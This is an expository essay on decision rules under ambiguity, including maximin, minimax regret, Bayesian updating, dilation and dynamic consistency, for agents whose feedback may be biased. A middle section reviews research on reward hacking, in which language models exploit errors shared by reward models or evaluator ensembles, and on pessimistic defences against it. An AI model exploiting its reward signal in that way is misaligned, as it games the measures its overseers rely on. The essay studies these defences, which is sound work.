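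*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) uses a problem of this form as its introductory example. Let a be the probability that the agent uses the new style, or the share of its tasks where it does. The agent's average true reward, measured relative to the default, is a · u.

Under maximin, the worst case is u = m − k, where the agent earns a · (m − k). If m is below k, this payoff is negative for every a above 0, so the agent keeps the default.

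A Bayesian whose prior treats errors in either direction as equally likely expects u to equal m, so it expects to earn a · m and switches completely whenever m is positive.

Under minimax regret, the agent has two possible mistakes to balance. If the new style is better, it loses up to m + k on the share of tasks where it keeps the default. If the new style is worse, it loses up to k − m on the share where it switches. As in the earlier mixture of following and checking, the largest regret is smallest where the two losses are equal:

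(m + k) · (1 − a) = (k − m) · a

a = (m + k) / (2k)

largest regret = (k + m) · (k − m) / (2k)

This holds when m is between −k and k. Outside that range the sign of u is certain, and the agent uses the better style. With m = 0.2 and k = 0.5, the agent uses the new style with probability 0.7, and its largest regret is 0.21.

| Rule | Probability of the new style | Reward if the feedback is exactly right | Lowest possible reward | Largest regret |
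|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Bayes, symmetric prior | 1 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minimax regret | 0.7 | 0.14 | −0.21 | 0.21 |

The maximin agent gives up a possible gain of 0.7 to avoid a possible loss of 0.3. If m were 0.49, it would still keep the default, giving up a possible gain of 0.99 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. The minimax regret agent would then use the new style 99% of the time. But if m were −0.49, it would still use the new style 1% of the time, which seems hard to justify to anyone who has seen the ratings.

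Maxmin expected utility is less extreme than maximin. If the designers start from the symmetric prior and distrust it by ε, the new style's lowest expected advantage is m − εk. The agent switches if this is positive, which here requires ε to be below 0.4.

The Bayesian's choice of the new style depends heavily on its prior about rater bias being symmetric. A Bayesian that expected raters to overrate the new style by 0.25 would also keep the default, even without a worst-case rule.

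### When every rule is admissible

So far the agent has known m exactly. In practice it estimates m from a limited number of ratings, so the estimate has sampling noise as well as possible bias. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) study this combination in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, assuming that the noise is normally distributed with known variance and that, for a range of average readings, the new action could be either better or worse than the default.

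Under these conditions every decision rule is admissible, even one under which the agent switches only when the ratings favour the default. To prove this, suppose some rule B dominated another rule A.

1. Take any average reading in that region. In one world with this average the new action is better, so an agent following B must switch at least as often as one following A.
2. In another world with the same average the new action is worse, so the agent following B must switch at most as often.
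3. The readings are equally probable in both worlds, so the two agents switch equally often.
4. This is true throughout the region. With normal noise, two rules that lead to switching equally often for every average in a region must agree on practically every reading. (Statisticians call this property completeness.) B is then the same rule as A, so it can't dominate it.

Dominance is much more useful when the feedback has noise but no bias. Karlin and Rubin showed in 1956 that an agent with a single normal reading should then consider only cutoff rules, under which it switches if the reading is above some number, because any other rule is dominated by some cutoff rule.

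The result depends on the kind of noise. Montiel Olea and colleagues give a counterexample in which neither the noise nor the bias can exceed 1 in either direction. A reading above 2 then proves that the new action is better, and a reading below −2 proves that it is worse. An agent that always tosses a coin does worse than one that tosses it only when the reading is between −2 and 2 and otherwise follows the reading. Normal noise is unbounded, so no reading can prove which action is better.

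One argument for the Bayesian rule is that, by the complete class theorem, a Bayesian with a suitable prior avoids dominated options. That argument is weaker here because none of the options is dominated.

### Ignoring the data

Montiel Olea and colleagues' second result is that a maximin agent may as well ignore its feedback if the default's worst payoff is the same among the worlds where the new action is no better as among all worlds. No agent can beat the default in worlds where the new action is no better, so no rule has a better worst case than never switching. If the default's value is known, the condition holds as long as there is at least one such world.

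The maximin agent switched when m was above k if readings were exact, but with normal noise and no limit on how bad the new action might be, no reading is high enough to make it switch. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the agent plans to switch only if the reading is above 10. In a world where the new action is worse and the average reading is −1, there is still a tiny probability that noise will produce such a reading. The plan's expected payoff in that world is therefore slightly below the default's, so maximin rejects the plan.

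The condition fails in the earlier insurance example. The default paid least when the feedback was intact, which was also when following the feedback was better, and the maximin agent followed it. If both actions could be arbitrarily bad, every rule would have the same worst case, so maximin would not favor any of them.

### Why minimax regret needs a coin

An agent that minimises its largest regret does use its data, but it sometimes has to randomise. Suppose it has one reading, with a standard error of σ and a possible bias of up to k. If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the agent switches if the reading is positive and doesn't if it is negative. If k is larger, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret. Among these, every rule that never makes the agent less likely to switch as the reading rises must randomise at some readings.

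The threshold comes from a simple calculation. Suppose the agent acts on the sign alone, the average reading is μ, and the new action is really worse than the default by k − μ. The agent switches if the reading is positive, which has probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its expected regret is

(k − μ) · Φ(μ/σ)

At μ = 0, the regret is k/2. A small increase in μ reduces the loss from the mistake, which lowers the regret at a rate of 1/2, but it also makes the mistake more likely, which raises the regret at a rate of k / (σ√(2π)). When k is above σ√(π/2), the second effect is larger, so clearer feedback increases the agent's regret because it is more reliably wrong. With k = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, an agent that acts on the sign alone has a maximum regret of about 0.34, and hedging reduces this to 0.25.

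Montiel Olea and colleagues compare two ways to hedge. Under a smooth rule, the agent switches with probability

Φ( Y / √(2k²/π − σ²) )

Under a piecewise rule, the agent never switches when the reading Y is below −ρ, always switches when it is above ρ, and in between switches with probability (Y + ρ) / (2ρ), where ρ is slightly less than k. For a reading of 0.2, the piecewise and smooth rules both give a switching probability of about 0.70, the same as without noise. For a reading of 0.6, the estimated advantage is between 0.1 and 1.1, so bias alone couldn't make the new action worse. The agent always switches at this reading under the piecewise rule, but only 94% of the time under the smooth one. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the piecewise rule randomises over the narrowest range of readings in a broad class of minimax regret rules.

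More data can therefore make the agent hedge more. With a reading of 0.2, the agent would switch outright if the standard error were 0.5, but only 70% of the time if it were 0.1. This happens because a noisy sample already works somewhat like a coin toss, whereas with precise data the agent has to randomize its choice itself.

Designers can also use the piecewise rule to find how biased the feedback could be before the agent should hedge. For a reading of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, that bias is about 0.146, somewhat more than the 0.1 needed to reverse the reading.

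These rules assume normal noise and possibilities that are symmetric around zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues (2026) extend them to large samples that are only approximately normal, including yes-or-no outcomes, some of which may be corrupt. When noise is negligible compared with bias, they recommend putting the estimate directly into (m + k) / (2k).

The threshold disappears if large regrets count for more than small ones. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, minimise worst-case average squared regret and find that the agent should always split its tasks between the two actions. Even if the feedback cannot be biased, an agent whose reading is one standard error above zero should use the new action on about 92% of tasks. As the possible bias grows, that share moves towards one half.

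### Caution that comes from the stakes

In the example of the two writing styles, the possible gain was larger than the possible loss, so the maximin agent refused to switch only because of its rule. An agent may also hold back because a mistake would be very harmful, and then maximizing expected value can lead to the same caution.

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) describes an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but plans for the worst of a set of outcome distributions around its current prediction. The size of the set is proportional to the entropy of the agent's beliefs, a measure of how unsure it is, so the agent becomes less cautious as it learns.

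They illustrate this with an "ambiguous bridge". The agent can sprint across at a cost of 1 or crawl at a cost of 20. Reaching the other side is worth 100 and falling is worth −1,000. A crawling agent always gets across, while a sprinting one gets across in benign conditions and falls in hostile ones. Let q be the agent's probability that conditions are benign, and H the entropy of its beliefs. For each action, worst-case planning moves up to H of the probability from getting across to falling. As long as q is larger than H, this gives

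value of sprinting = −1 + 100(q − H) − 1,000(1 − q + H) = −1,001 + 1,100(q − H)

value of crawling = −20 + 100 − 1,100H = 80 − 1,100H

The two are equal at q = 1,081/1,100, so the agent crawls until it is about 98.3% confident that conditions are benign.

H cancels out, so this threshold does not come from the caution of a worst-case rule. An ordinary Bayesian compares −1,001 + 1,100q with 80 and switches at the same point. Sprinting gains 19 if conditions are benign and loses 1,081 if they are hostile, so it is a good bet only if benign conditions are at least about 57 times as likely as hostile ones. If falling were worth −100 instead of −1,000, the threshold would drop to 90.5% for both agents. Ganguly and Křetínský attribute the threshold to the rewards and note that the cancellation is specific to symmetric cases like this one.

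This happens because the set of distributions allows a crawling agent to fall too, even though crawling is safe in both kinds of conditions. If the agent knew that crawling was safe, H would count only against sprinting. The threshold would rise to about 99.8%, so the agent would sprint only if the chance of hostile conditions was below 0.2%, while the Bayesian would accept up to 1.7%. That extra caution comes from the decision rule. A maximin agent would never sprint while hostile conditions remained possible.

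### Pessimistic reward models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they train on human feedback. They usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a problem called reward hacking. As a precaution, developers can train several reward models (an ensemble) and combine their scores pessimistically.

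In 2023 Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine them: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can give more weight to the reward models with low scores, but who pays a price for moving away from equal weights. The price is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. If r is the score that each reward model gives an answer, the combined score is

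−β · ln( average of e^(−r/β) )

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the weights, so the formula gives the average, which a Bayesian with equal confidence in every model would also use. As β approaches 0, the formula approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the disagreement penalty.

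Real scores may be far from normally distributed, and the penalty can then be badly wrong. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and the other two score it at 0.

| β | Combined score by the formula | Average minus the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

The last two penalised scores are lower than the score from even the most critical reward model, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models could justify this. The penalty is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

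### Errors that every judge shares

Pessimism over an ensemble of reward models helps only if at least one member gives the bad output a low score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, particularly when the members differed from the start of training rather than only in the final stage. But some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

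*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains why by dividing each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own:

judge's score = true quality + shared error + own error

Averaging the judges' scores reduces their individual errors but not the error they share, and disagreement between judges measures only the individual errors. The shared error does no harm if it is the same for every answer to a question, because the ranking of the answers doesn't change. If it is larger for some answers than for others, the language model can exploit it.

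Suppose five judges all overrate flattering answers by 0.3 and otherwise make no errors. The disagreement penalty is then 0, and the lowest score and the average are both 0.3 too high. In the bounded-error problem, k has to cover this shared error, so the spread of an ensemble is a poor guide to k. An ensemble can also make an agent cautious in the wrong places, by penalising sound answers that divide the judges and not penalising bad answers that they all overrate. Hahami and colleagues report that Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the lowest score can work worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated.

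In experiments reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an error shared by several evaluators came to dominate training. A language model learned to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset using the judgments of several evaluator models instead of the correct answers. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward from the evaluators kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

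### What penalties cost in practice

A penalty can instead depend on how unfamiliar an answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this on a small language model that writes up to 512 answers to each question and submits the one with the highest score. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K questions. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract the error from the answer's score. This could catch a mistake that every judge makes, provided the answers that exploit it look unusual.

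The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates. MATH-500 is a harder mathematics test, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell as a larger search found more answers that the model overrated. The penalty prevented most of that fall. In a separate GSM8K test, every penalty strength tested did better than no penalty, so caution did no visible harm there.

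The last row is more surprising, because the penalty alone ignores the reward model's score. Ignoring it lowered performance on GSM8K by less than one percentage point and raised it by 11 points on BIG-Bench Hard, where the reward model was badly misleading. An agent that knew which kind of task it faced could do well on both, but it would need outside evidence to tell them apart.

These tests probably understate the harm caution can do, since correct answers to school mathematics problems usually look alike. A penalty on unfamiliar answers would do more harm where the best answer is original. Yu and colleagues similarly call an earlier method by Huang and colleagues "overly conservative" because it keeps the selected answers close to typical ones whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. Max-min training against correlated rewards, another cautious method, earned less true reward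 than ORPO in three of five environments.

There is also some evidence that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, first trained a language model on stored preferences at three levels of conservatism, meaning how closely it had to stay to a reference model. They then trained it further against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking in the second stage rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because three results would fall in rising order by chance one time in six, and for most of the training the gap they measured was negative, which by their definition means no hacking.

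The drawback of caution is easier to miss in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026). Its agents move around a grid of 100 squares with a goal worth 10 and three traps. Each visit to a trap earns a reward of 4, although the designers don't want the agent there. The cautious agent discounts an action's value when its own estimates disagree or when simulated raters do. Over the last 100 episodes it visited traps 274 times, 93.6% less than the standard agent, which visited them about 4,290 times. The cautious agent's mean reward per episode was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for the standard agent.

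Singha explains that the low reward is intentional, because the figure includes the rewards from traps. But for all five agents, the mean reward is almost exactly 4.1 times the number of trap visits per episode, minus 10. An agent would get that total over 100 steps if each step into a trap gave a reward of 4, every other step gave −0.1, and it never reached the goal. So the cautious agent seems to have avoided the real reward at the goal as well as the false ones in the traps. An agent that never moved would have done even better if judged only by the number of trap visits.

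## Whether choices stay consistent as evidence and options change

Suppose the agent, which can follow its feedback, check it or fall back on a safe default, gains a fourth option of doing the opposite of what the feedback recommends. This option earns a true reward of 0 if the feedback is intact and 1.0 if it is corrupt. The best reward available under corrupt feedback therefore rises from 0.45 to 1.0, which raises the regret of each of the other three options in that state by 0.55.

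| Option | Regret if intact | Regret if corrupt | Largest regret before | Largest regret now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Check first | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Fall back | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Do the opposite | 1.00 | 0 | – | 1.00 |

Under minimax regret, adding the new option makes an agent that can't randomize between options switch from checking to falling back. The agent makes this switch even though it doesn't choose the new option and the payoffs of checking and falling back haven't changed.

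### Options that matter without being chosen

Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that adding an option shouldn't change the agent's choice unless the agent chooses the new option. Bayesian expected value, maximin and maxmin expected utility all satisfy it, because the score they give an option doesn't depend on which other options are available.

Randomising doesn't solve the problem. In this example, an agent that can randomise would do the opposite of the signal about 23% of the time and check otherwise, so the new option is no longer irrelevant. But if doing the opposite brought −5 instead of 0 with intact feedback, the agent would never use it, yet adding it would still make the agent switch from a mixture of following and checking to always falling back.

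Removing an option can have the same effect. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) describes a player who minimises her largest expected regret over a set of priors and is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of the three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* points out that an agent using minimax regret can even have cyclic preferences if it compares only two options at a time. Suppose option A is worth 2, 1 and 0 in three states of the world, B is worth 0, 2 and 1, and C is worth 1, 0 and 2. Between A and B, the largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the agent chooses A. Similarly, it chooses B over C, and C over A. It would therefore pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A.

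Menu dependence also gives other people a way to influence the decision. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* describes this risk for a planner choosing between projects from several firms. A firm could raise the regret of a rival's project in one scenario by proposing an extra project that does very well in that scenario but has no chance of winning. Likewise, someone who can add to an agent's list of options can change what it does without altering its feedback.

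Defenders of minimax regret answer that regret should depend on the available options, because it measures avoidable loss. When no option brought more than 0.45 under corrupt feedback, an agent that checked lost only 0.05. Once the agent can also do the opposite of the recommendation, it loses 0.60 by checking. This explains why the regrets change, but it is a weaker reason for switching from checking to the default, since the difference between those two options is the same in each state as before. An agent that gets a yes-or-no recommendation could also always have done the opposite, so whether it checks or takes the default depends on whether its designers listed that option.

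### The axioms for minimax regret

Minimax regret's ranking of options can change with the set of options available, so Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye stated their axioms for it in terms of what an agent chooses from each set. Halpern and Leung's version gives the agent a separate ranking for each set. These rankings satisfy all the axioms for maxmin expected utility except certainty-independence.

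The other axioms limit how far the ranking can depend on the options available:

- If the agent mixes every available act with the same third act, the ranking doesn't change.
- If two acts each have the same outcome in every state, their ranking doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Adding acts that are not strictly best in any state doesn't change the ranking of the others.

One of the axioms Stoye used to derive regret rules replaces the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It covers only added options that are never strictly best, so it doesn't apply to doing the opposite of the signal, which is strictly best when the feedback is corrupt. Stoye showed that the axioms lead to Gamma-minimax regret when combined with a further condition on mixtures with constant acts. With a symmetry axiom, which in essence keeps the agent from treating some states as more likely than others, they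 lead to minimax regret over all states.

The choice of axioms doesn't determine which rule is better. Maxmin expected utility satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives but violates the first axiom on the list, and minimax regret does the reverse. The Bayesian rule satisfies both.

### Options that are no longer available

An agent that acts over several steps loses options as it goes, because each action rules out some plans. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether it should still measure its regret against those plans. They use the example of a student with an exam in two days, who doesn't know whether it will be hard. These payoffs fit their conditions:

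| Plan | Payoff if easy | Payoff if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Play both days | 8 | 2 | 9 |

On the first day, the student plays and intends to study on the second. If she then compares only the two plans still open to her, the best payoff with a hard exam drops from 11 to 4. Her largest possible regret is now 4 if she studies and 2 if she plays, so she plays again. She ends up following the plan she had ranked last, although she has learned nothing new about the exam.

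If she keeps the lost plan in the comparison, the regrets remain 7 and 9, and she studies as intended. Halpern and Leung prove that this prevents such reversals whenever the agent gets no new information. But plans the agent can no longer carry out then affect what it does, which many decision theorists consider irrational. A "sophisticated" student would instead foresee that if she plays on the first day, she won't study on the second. She would therefore compare studying on both days with playing on both, and study on both.

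### Feedback that leaves the agent knowing less

New evidence also causes problems for an agent with a set of priors. Suppose the agent has finished a piece of work that is good with probability 1/2. It can submit the work and receive 1 if the work is good and 0 if it is bad, or it can take a guaranteed 0.4. Before it decides, a rater reports whether the work is good, but an unknown fault flips the report with probability f, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

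Without the report, submitting is worth 0.5 under every prior in the set, so a maxmin agent submits. With the report, it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Both reports have probability 1/2 whatever f is, so

P(work is good, given the report "good") = 0.5 · (1 − f) / 0.5 = 1 − f

P(work is good, given the report "bad") = 0.5 · f / 0.5 = f

Both of these probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1, because f could be. After either report, the lowest expected value of submitting is therefore 0, so the agent takes the 0.4. It can foresee this, so it would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid hearing the report. By Good's theorem, a Bayesian agent would never give up anything to avoid this free report.

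Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation". *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) illustrates it with Peter Walley's example, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Grünwald and Halpern consider the dilation itself reasonable, since the first toss reveals nothing definite about the second. The inconsistency arises when an agent combines dilation with a worst-case rule.

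This can happen even when the agent knows something about f. It takes the 0.4 after either report whenever the possible values of f include some below 0.4 and some above 0.6. Gamma-minimax regret does somewhat better. An agent that can't randomise submits whether it decides before or after hearing the report. One that can randomise always submits if it decides before the report, but only 60% of the time if it decides afterwards.

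Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal with two games against a bookie who picks a prior from the set. If the bookie chooses f before the report comes in, the agent does best to plan on submitting the reported answer, which is worth 0.5. If the bookie chooses f after seeing the report, every report can be misleading, and the agent should take the 0.4. An agent that plans ahead is playing the first game, and one that updates each prior and then assumes the worst is playing the second. The first game seems the better model of a rater with a fixed error rate, because that rate doesn't depend on what the rater has just reported.

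### Why updating every possible prior teaches nothing

The set of priors behind maximin and minimax regret contains every possible distribution. An agent that updates all of them learns nothing at all. Suppose raters approve of good work 80% of the time and of bad work 30% of the time, and the agent gets ten approvals in a row. These favour "good" by about 18,000 to 1. But the set also contains a prior that favours "bad" by 18,000 to 1, and after the ten approvals that prior leaves the two equally likely. More generally, the agent can reach any posterior q by starting from

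prior(w) ∝ q(w) / P(evidence, given w)

If the set of priors contains every distribution and the evidence is possible in every state of the world, the set of posteriors also contains every distribution. This is why Lim and Park say that no learning occurs.

Smaller sets can have the same problem. Halpern and Leung consider a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each prior in the set fixes one value for that chance, so updating can't change it, and after 100 tosses the agent still has the full range.

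An agent that chooses a whole plan in advance still uses its evidence, because the plan's performance in each state depends on how the agent responds to the ratings. The minimax regret rules for noisy readings work this way. But it is unclear what the agent should prefer once it has the ratings, because updating every prior gives no useful answer. Lim and Park call this a more fundamental difficulty than the inconsistency of smaller sets.

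### Before the data and after it

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues work out when Gamma-minimax regret gives the same answer before and after seeing the data. Their main example has the same form as the choice between two writing styles, with a noisy reading and a bias of up to k. Under their set of priors, the average reading is equally likely to be m or −m, and the bias can be anything up to k.

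If m is below k, an agent that decides after the data uses the new style with probability (k + m)/(2k) when the reading is positive, and (k − m)/(2k) when it is negative. With m = 0.2 and k = 0.5, these are 70% and 30%. An agent that decides on a plan beforehand also considers the standard error σ. It simply acts on the sign of the reading if

(m + k) / (2k) ≥ Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the left side is 0.70 and the right side is 0.66, so the agent plans to switch outright after a positive reading. Once it has the reading, though, it would rather switch only 70% of the time. With σ = 0.1 the condition fails and the agent plans to hedge as well. One of its best plans then uses the new style 71% of the time after a positive reading, so in practice the two approaches nearly agree.

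Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that if the agent can randomise, the two approaches coincide only when m is at least k, which means bias can't change which style is better. If the agent can't randomise, they coincide exactly when the condition above holds. More data makes σ smaller, so when m is below k, the two approaches will eventually differ for an agent that keeps collecting data.

They explain the gap much as Grünwald and Halpern do, by whether an imaginary opponent chooses the prior before or after seeing the data. They don't recommend either approach, but when m is small enough and k large enough, some other rule has lower worst-case regret across the possible average readings than deciding afterwards does.

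### Committing to a plan

The simplest remedy is for the agent to choose the best plan in advance and stick to it. In the rater example, it submits its work regardless of the report and keeps its 0.5. Designers can write such a plan into software, but a regulator that has published an approval rule may find it hard to follow once the results are in.

The drawback is that the agent must sometimes do what looks wrong on the evidence. Suppose the designers know that f is at most 1/2, so the rater is never worse than a coin toss. After a "bad" report, the probability that the work is good is at most 1/2 and could be 0. The agent submits anyway, because a plan to submit only after a "good" report is worth just 0.45 when f is 1/2.

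Lim and Park give a more troubling example, in which a policymaker has two studies of a new policy, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in the target population may differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study's population, and by up to 1 from the effect in the second's. The best plan under minimax regret ignores the first study and adopts the policy only if the second finds a positive effect. If the first study finds an effect of 5 and the second finds −0.05, the plan rejects the policy, even though the first study's estimate is still 1.04 after subtracting the usual margin of error (1.96) and the largest possible bias (2).

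Any least favourable prior that justifies this plan puts all its probability on true effects of about 1.13 and −1.13. The first study's result would be nearly two standard errors above the larger value, so a policymaker who had committed to the plan would have good reason to abandon it.

### Rectangular sets of priors

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that a maxmin agent that updates each prior in its set is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular, a result cited in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020). A set is rectangular if it contains every prior that combines the probabilities of the reports from one member, the beliefs after the report "good" from a second and the beliefs after "bad" from a third.

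The set in the rater example isn't rectangular. It contains a prior under which the rater is always wrong (f = 1) and one under which the rater is always right (f = 0). Combining the first prior's posterior after a "good" rating with the second's after a "bad" rating gives a prior under which the work is certainly bad, but every prior in the set assigns probability 1/2 to the work being good.

The designers could add all such combinations. The probability that the work is good would then range from 0 to 1 even before the report, so the agent would take the 0.4 from the start. It would be consistent and have no reason to avoid the report, but only because it had given up the one fact it was sure of.

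Some sets are already rectangular. If an audit showed that half of all reports are positive, and that between 60% and 90% of positive reports and between 50% and 80% of negative reports are right, the designers could allow every combination of those figures without discarding anything they knew. But Halpern and Leung say that real problems often don't satisfy the condition.

They also extend it to regret, where the agent must keep comparing its choices with options it has lost. They cite Hayashi's proof that an agent which drops those options can be consistent only if it has a single prior at every stage after the first, which makes it a Bayesian from then on.

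### Weighting priors by their predictions

A different approach is to let evidence count against the priors that predicted it badly. Halpern and Leung's weighted sets make this possible. After some evidence E, the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule and also changes its weight:

new weight of p = old weight of p × p(E) / (largest value of weight × probability of E over the set)

If two priors lead to the same posterior, it keeps the larger weight.

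In their cupcake example, the robot at first gives a weight of 1 to both hypotheses, that one cake is broken and that ten are, and it stops to check. A passer-by then tells it that the first 100 of the 1,000 cakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the ten-cake hypothesis falls to about 0.39, which is low enough for the robot to carry on without checking. If the robot updated an unweighted set, it would stop to check even after hearing that 990 cakes were intact.

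With enough evidence from a stable source, the weight concentrates on the priors closest to the truth and the agent comes to act like a Bayesian. The source has to be stable because if someone changes the coin before every toss, evidence about one coin doesn't help the agent predict the next. An adversary that could change how it corrupts the feedback would make the source unstable.

Weights don't prevent dilation in the rater example. Each report has probability 1/2 whatever f is, so every prior keeps its weight. To change the weights, the agent would need to test the rater on work of known quality. If the rater were right about nine of ten such pieces, an f of 1/2 would have a weight of about 0.025, compared with 1 for an f of 0.1.

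*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes a similar method, in which the agent drops the priors that the evidence makes implausible and updates the rest. The agent can still reverse its earlier preferences, but the paper argues that this can be defensible because the agent has learned which of its priors to take seriously. That is a fair defence when the evidence favours some priors over others, but it doesn't cover the rater example, where the agent changes its mind without learning anything about f.

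### The infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian update makes an agent consistent by keeping a record of what its plan would have earned if the evidence had been different. Aryal and colleagues apply it to the distribution μ, scale λ and offset b of each member of the agent's set. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the new observation and 0 for the rest, and let g be the return the agent's policy gets in each history. The update is then

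(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · g])

The first part keeps only the histories that fit the observation. The second adds to the offset the expected return from the histories that the first part ruled out. Finally, the agent rescales the whole set so that a return of 0 is worth 0 and a return of 1 is worth 1.

In the rater example, suppose the agent had planned to submit after either report, and the report is "good". For a given f, the branch with the report "bad" would have brought an expected 0.5f, which goes into the offset. Before rescaling, the agent's two choices are worth

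submit: 0.5 · (1 − f) + 0.5 · f = 0.5

take the sure 0.4: 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · f = 0.2 + 0.5f

Submitting is worth 0.5 for every f, while the sure reward is worth only 0.2 in the worst case, when f is 0, so the agent submits as planned. Rescaling changes both values but not which is larger. If f makes the report "good" misleading, it would also have made the report "bad" misleading, in a direction that helped the agent, and the offset includes this effect.

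If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for both choices, so it can't affect the decision and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The update also takes little computation in small problems. It is linear, so an agent that stores only the corner points of its set never has to add new ones.

The formula has much the same drawbacks as committing to a plan. The agent's choice depends on what it would have done after a report it knows it didn't get, and it will stick to its plan even where the evidence makes that plan look foolish. The formula also needs values for all the branches the agent has ruled out, and these are hard to provide in a long task.

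### Averaging over the data

Lim and Park start from the other end, by fixing how the agent will decide once it has the data. For each possible data set z, it will use some set of beliefs Q(z), which could simply be all the states within a confidence interval. Beforehand, it ranks plans by averaging their worst cases over the data, using a probability distribution m(z):

max over plans of Σ m(z) · [ min over p in Q(z) of Σ p(w) · V(plan's action after z, w) ]

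Each bracket depends only on what the agent does after one particular z. The best plan therefore takes the action with the highest worst-case expected value after each z, and the agent has no reason to abandon it later. A second version replaces the lowest expected value with the largest expected regret.

The first version rests on a weak form of the sure-thing principle, which says that if two plans differ only in what the agent does after z, their ranking must not depend on what it does after other data. Lim and Park take this as an axiom and prove that an agent ranks plans by the formula above exactly when it satisfies the axiom, follows ordinary expected utility for bets on the data, and follows maxmin expected utility after each z.

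The agent therefore needs probabilities for the data, though not for states of the world. A designer may well know how often raters give perfect scores without knowing how often those scores are deserved. If the agent can choose any plan, m(z) does not affect its action after a given z, but it still matters when the agent compares whole plans, for instance to decide whether feedback is worth paying for.

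In the rater example, Q(z) would contain every probability from 0 to 1 after either report, and the agent would take the 0.4. Its action would match its plan, but it would earn less than an agent that ignores the report. It would still give up some payoff to refuse the report and keep its belief of 1/2, if it could.

The regret version does better on ordinary, unbiased data. Lim and Park apply it to an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. A random half learned how many other men support women working outside the home, and the researchers recorded which men then signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 uninformed men. The usual minimax regret rule scores each treatment by its number of successes minus half its number of participants. This gives −8 for informing men and −7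 for not informing them, so the rule favors not informing them.

The same thing happened in 17 other subgroups where a conventional test at the 10% level or stricter favoured informing men. Lim and Park's rule minimises the largest regret over a confidence interval. Here, that means informing men whenever the estimated effect is positive, which it is in all 18 subgroups. The subgroups overlap and come from a search through many, so they don't show how often the two rules would disagree in practice.

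## Which rule should govern a deployed system

Whether to keep a plan after seeing the evidence depends partly on who is deciding. Designers choose a policy before deployment, without seeing the feedback their agent will receive, and are responsible for the results. The agent chooses later, based on what it has observed. Some arguments for a decision rule matter a great deal to one and very little to the other.

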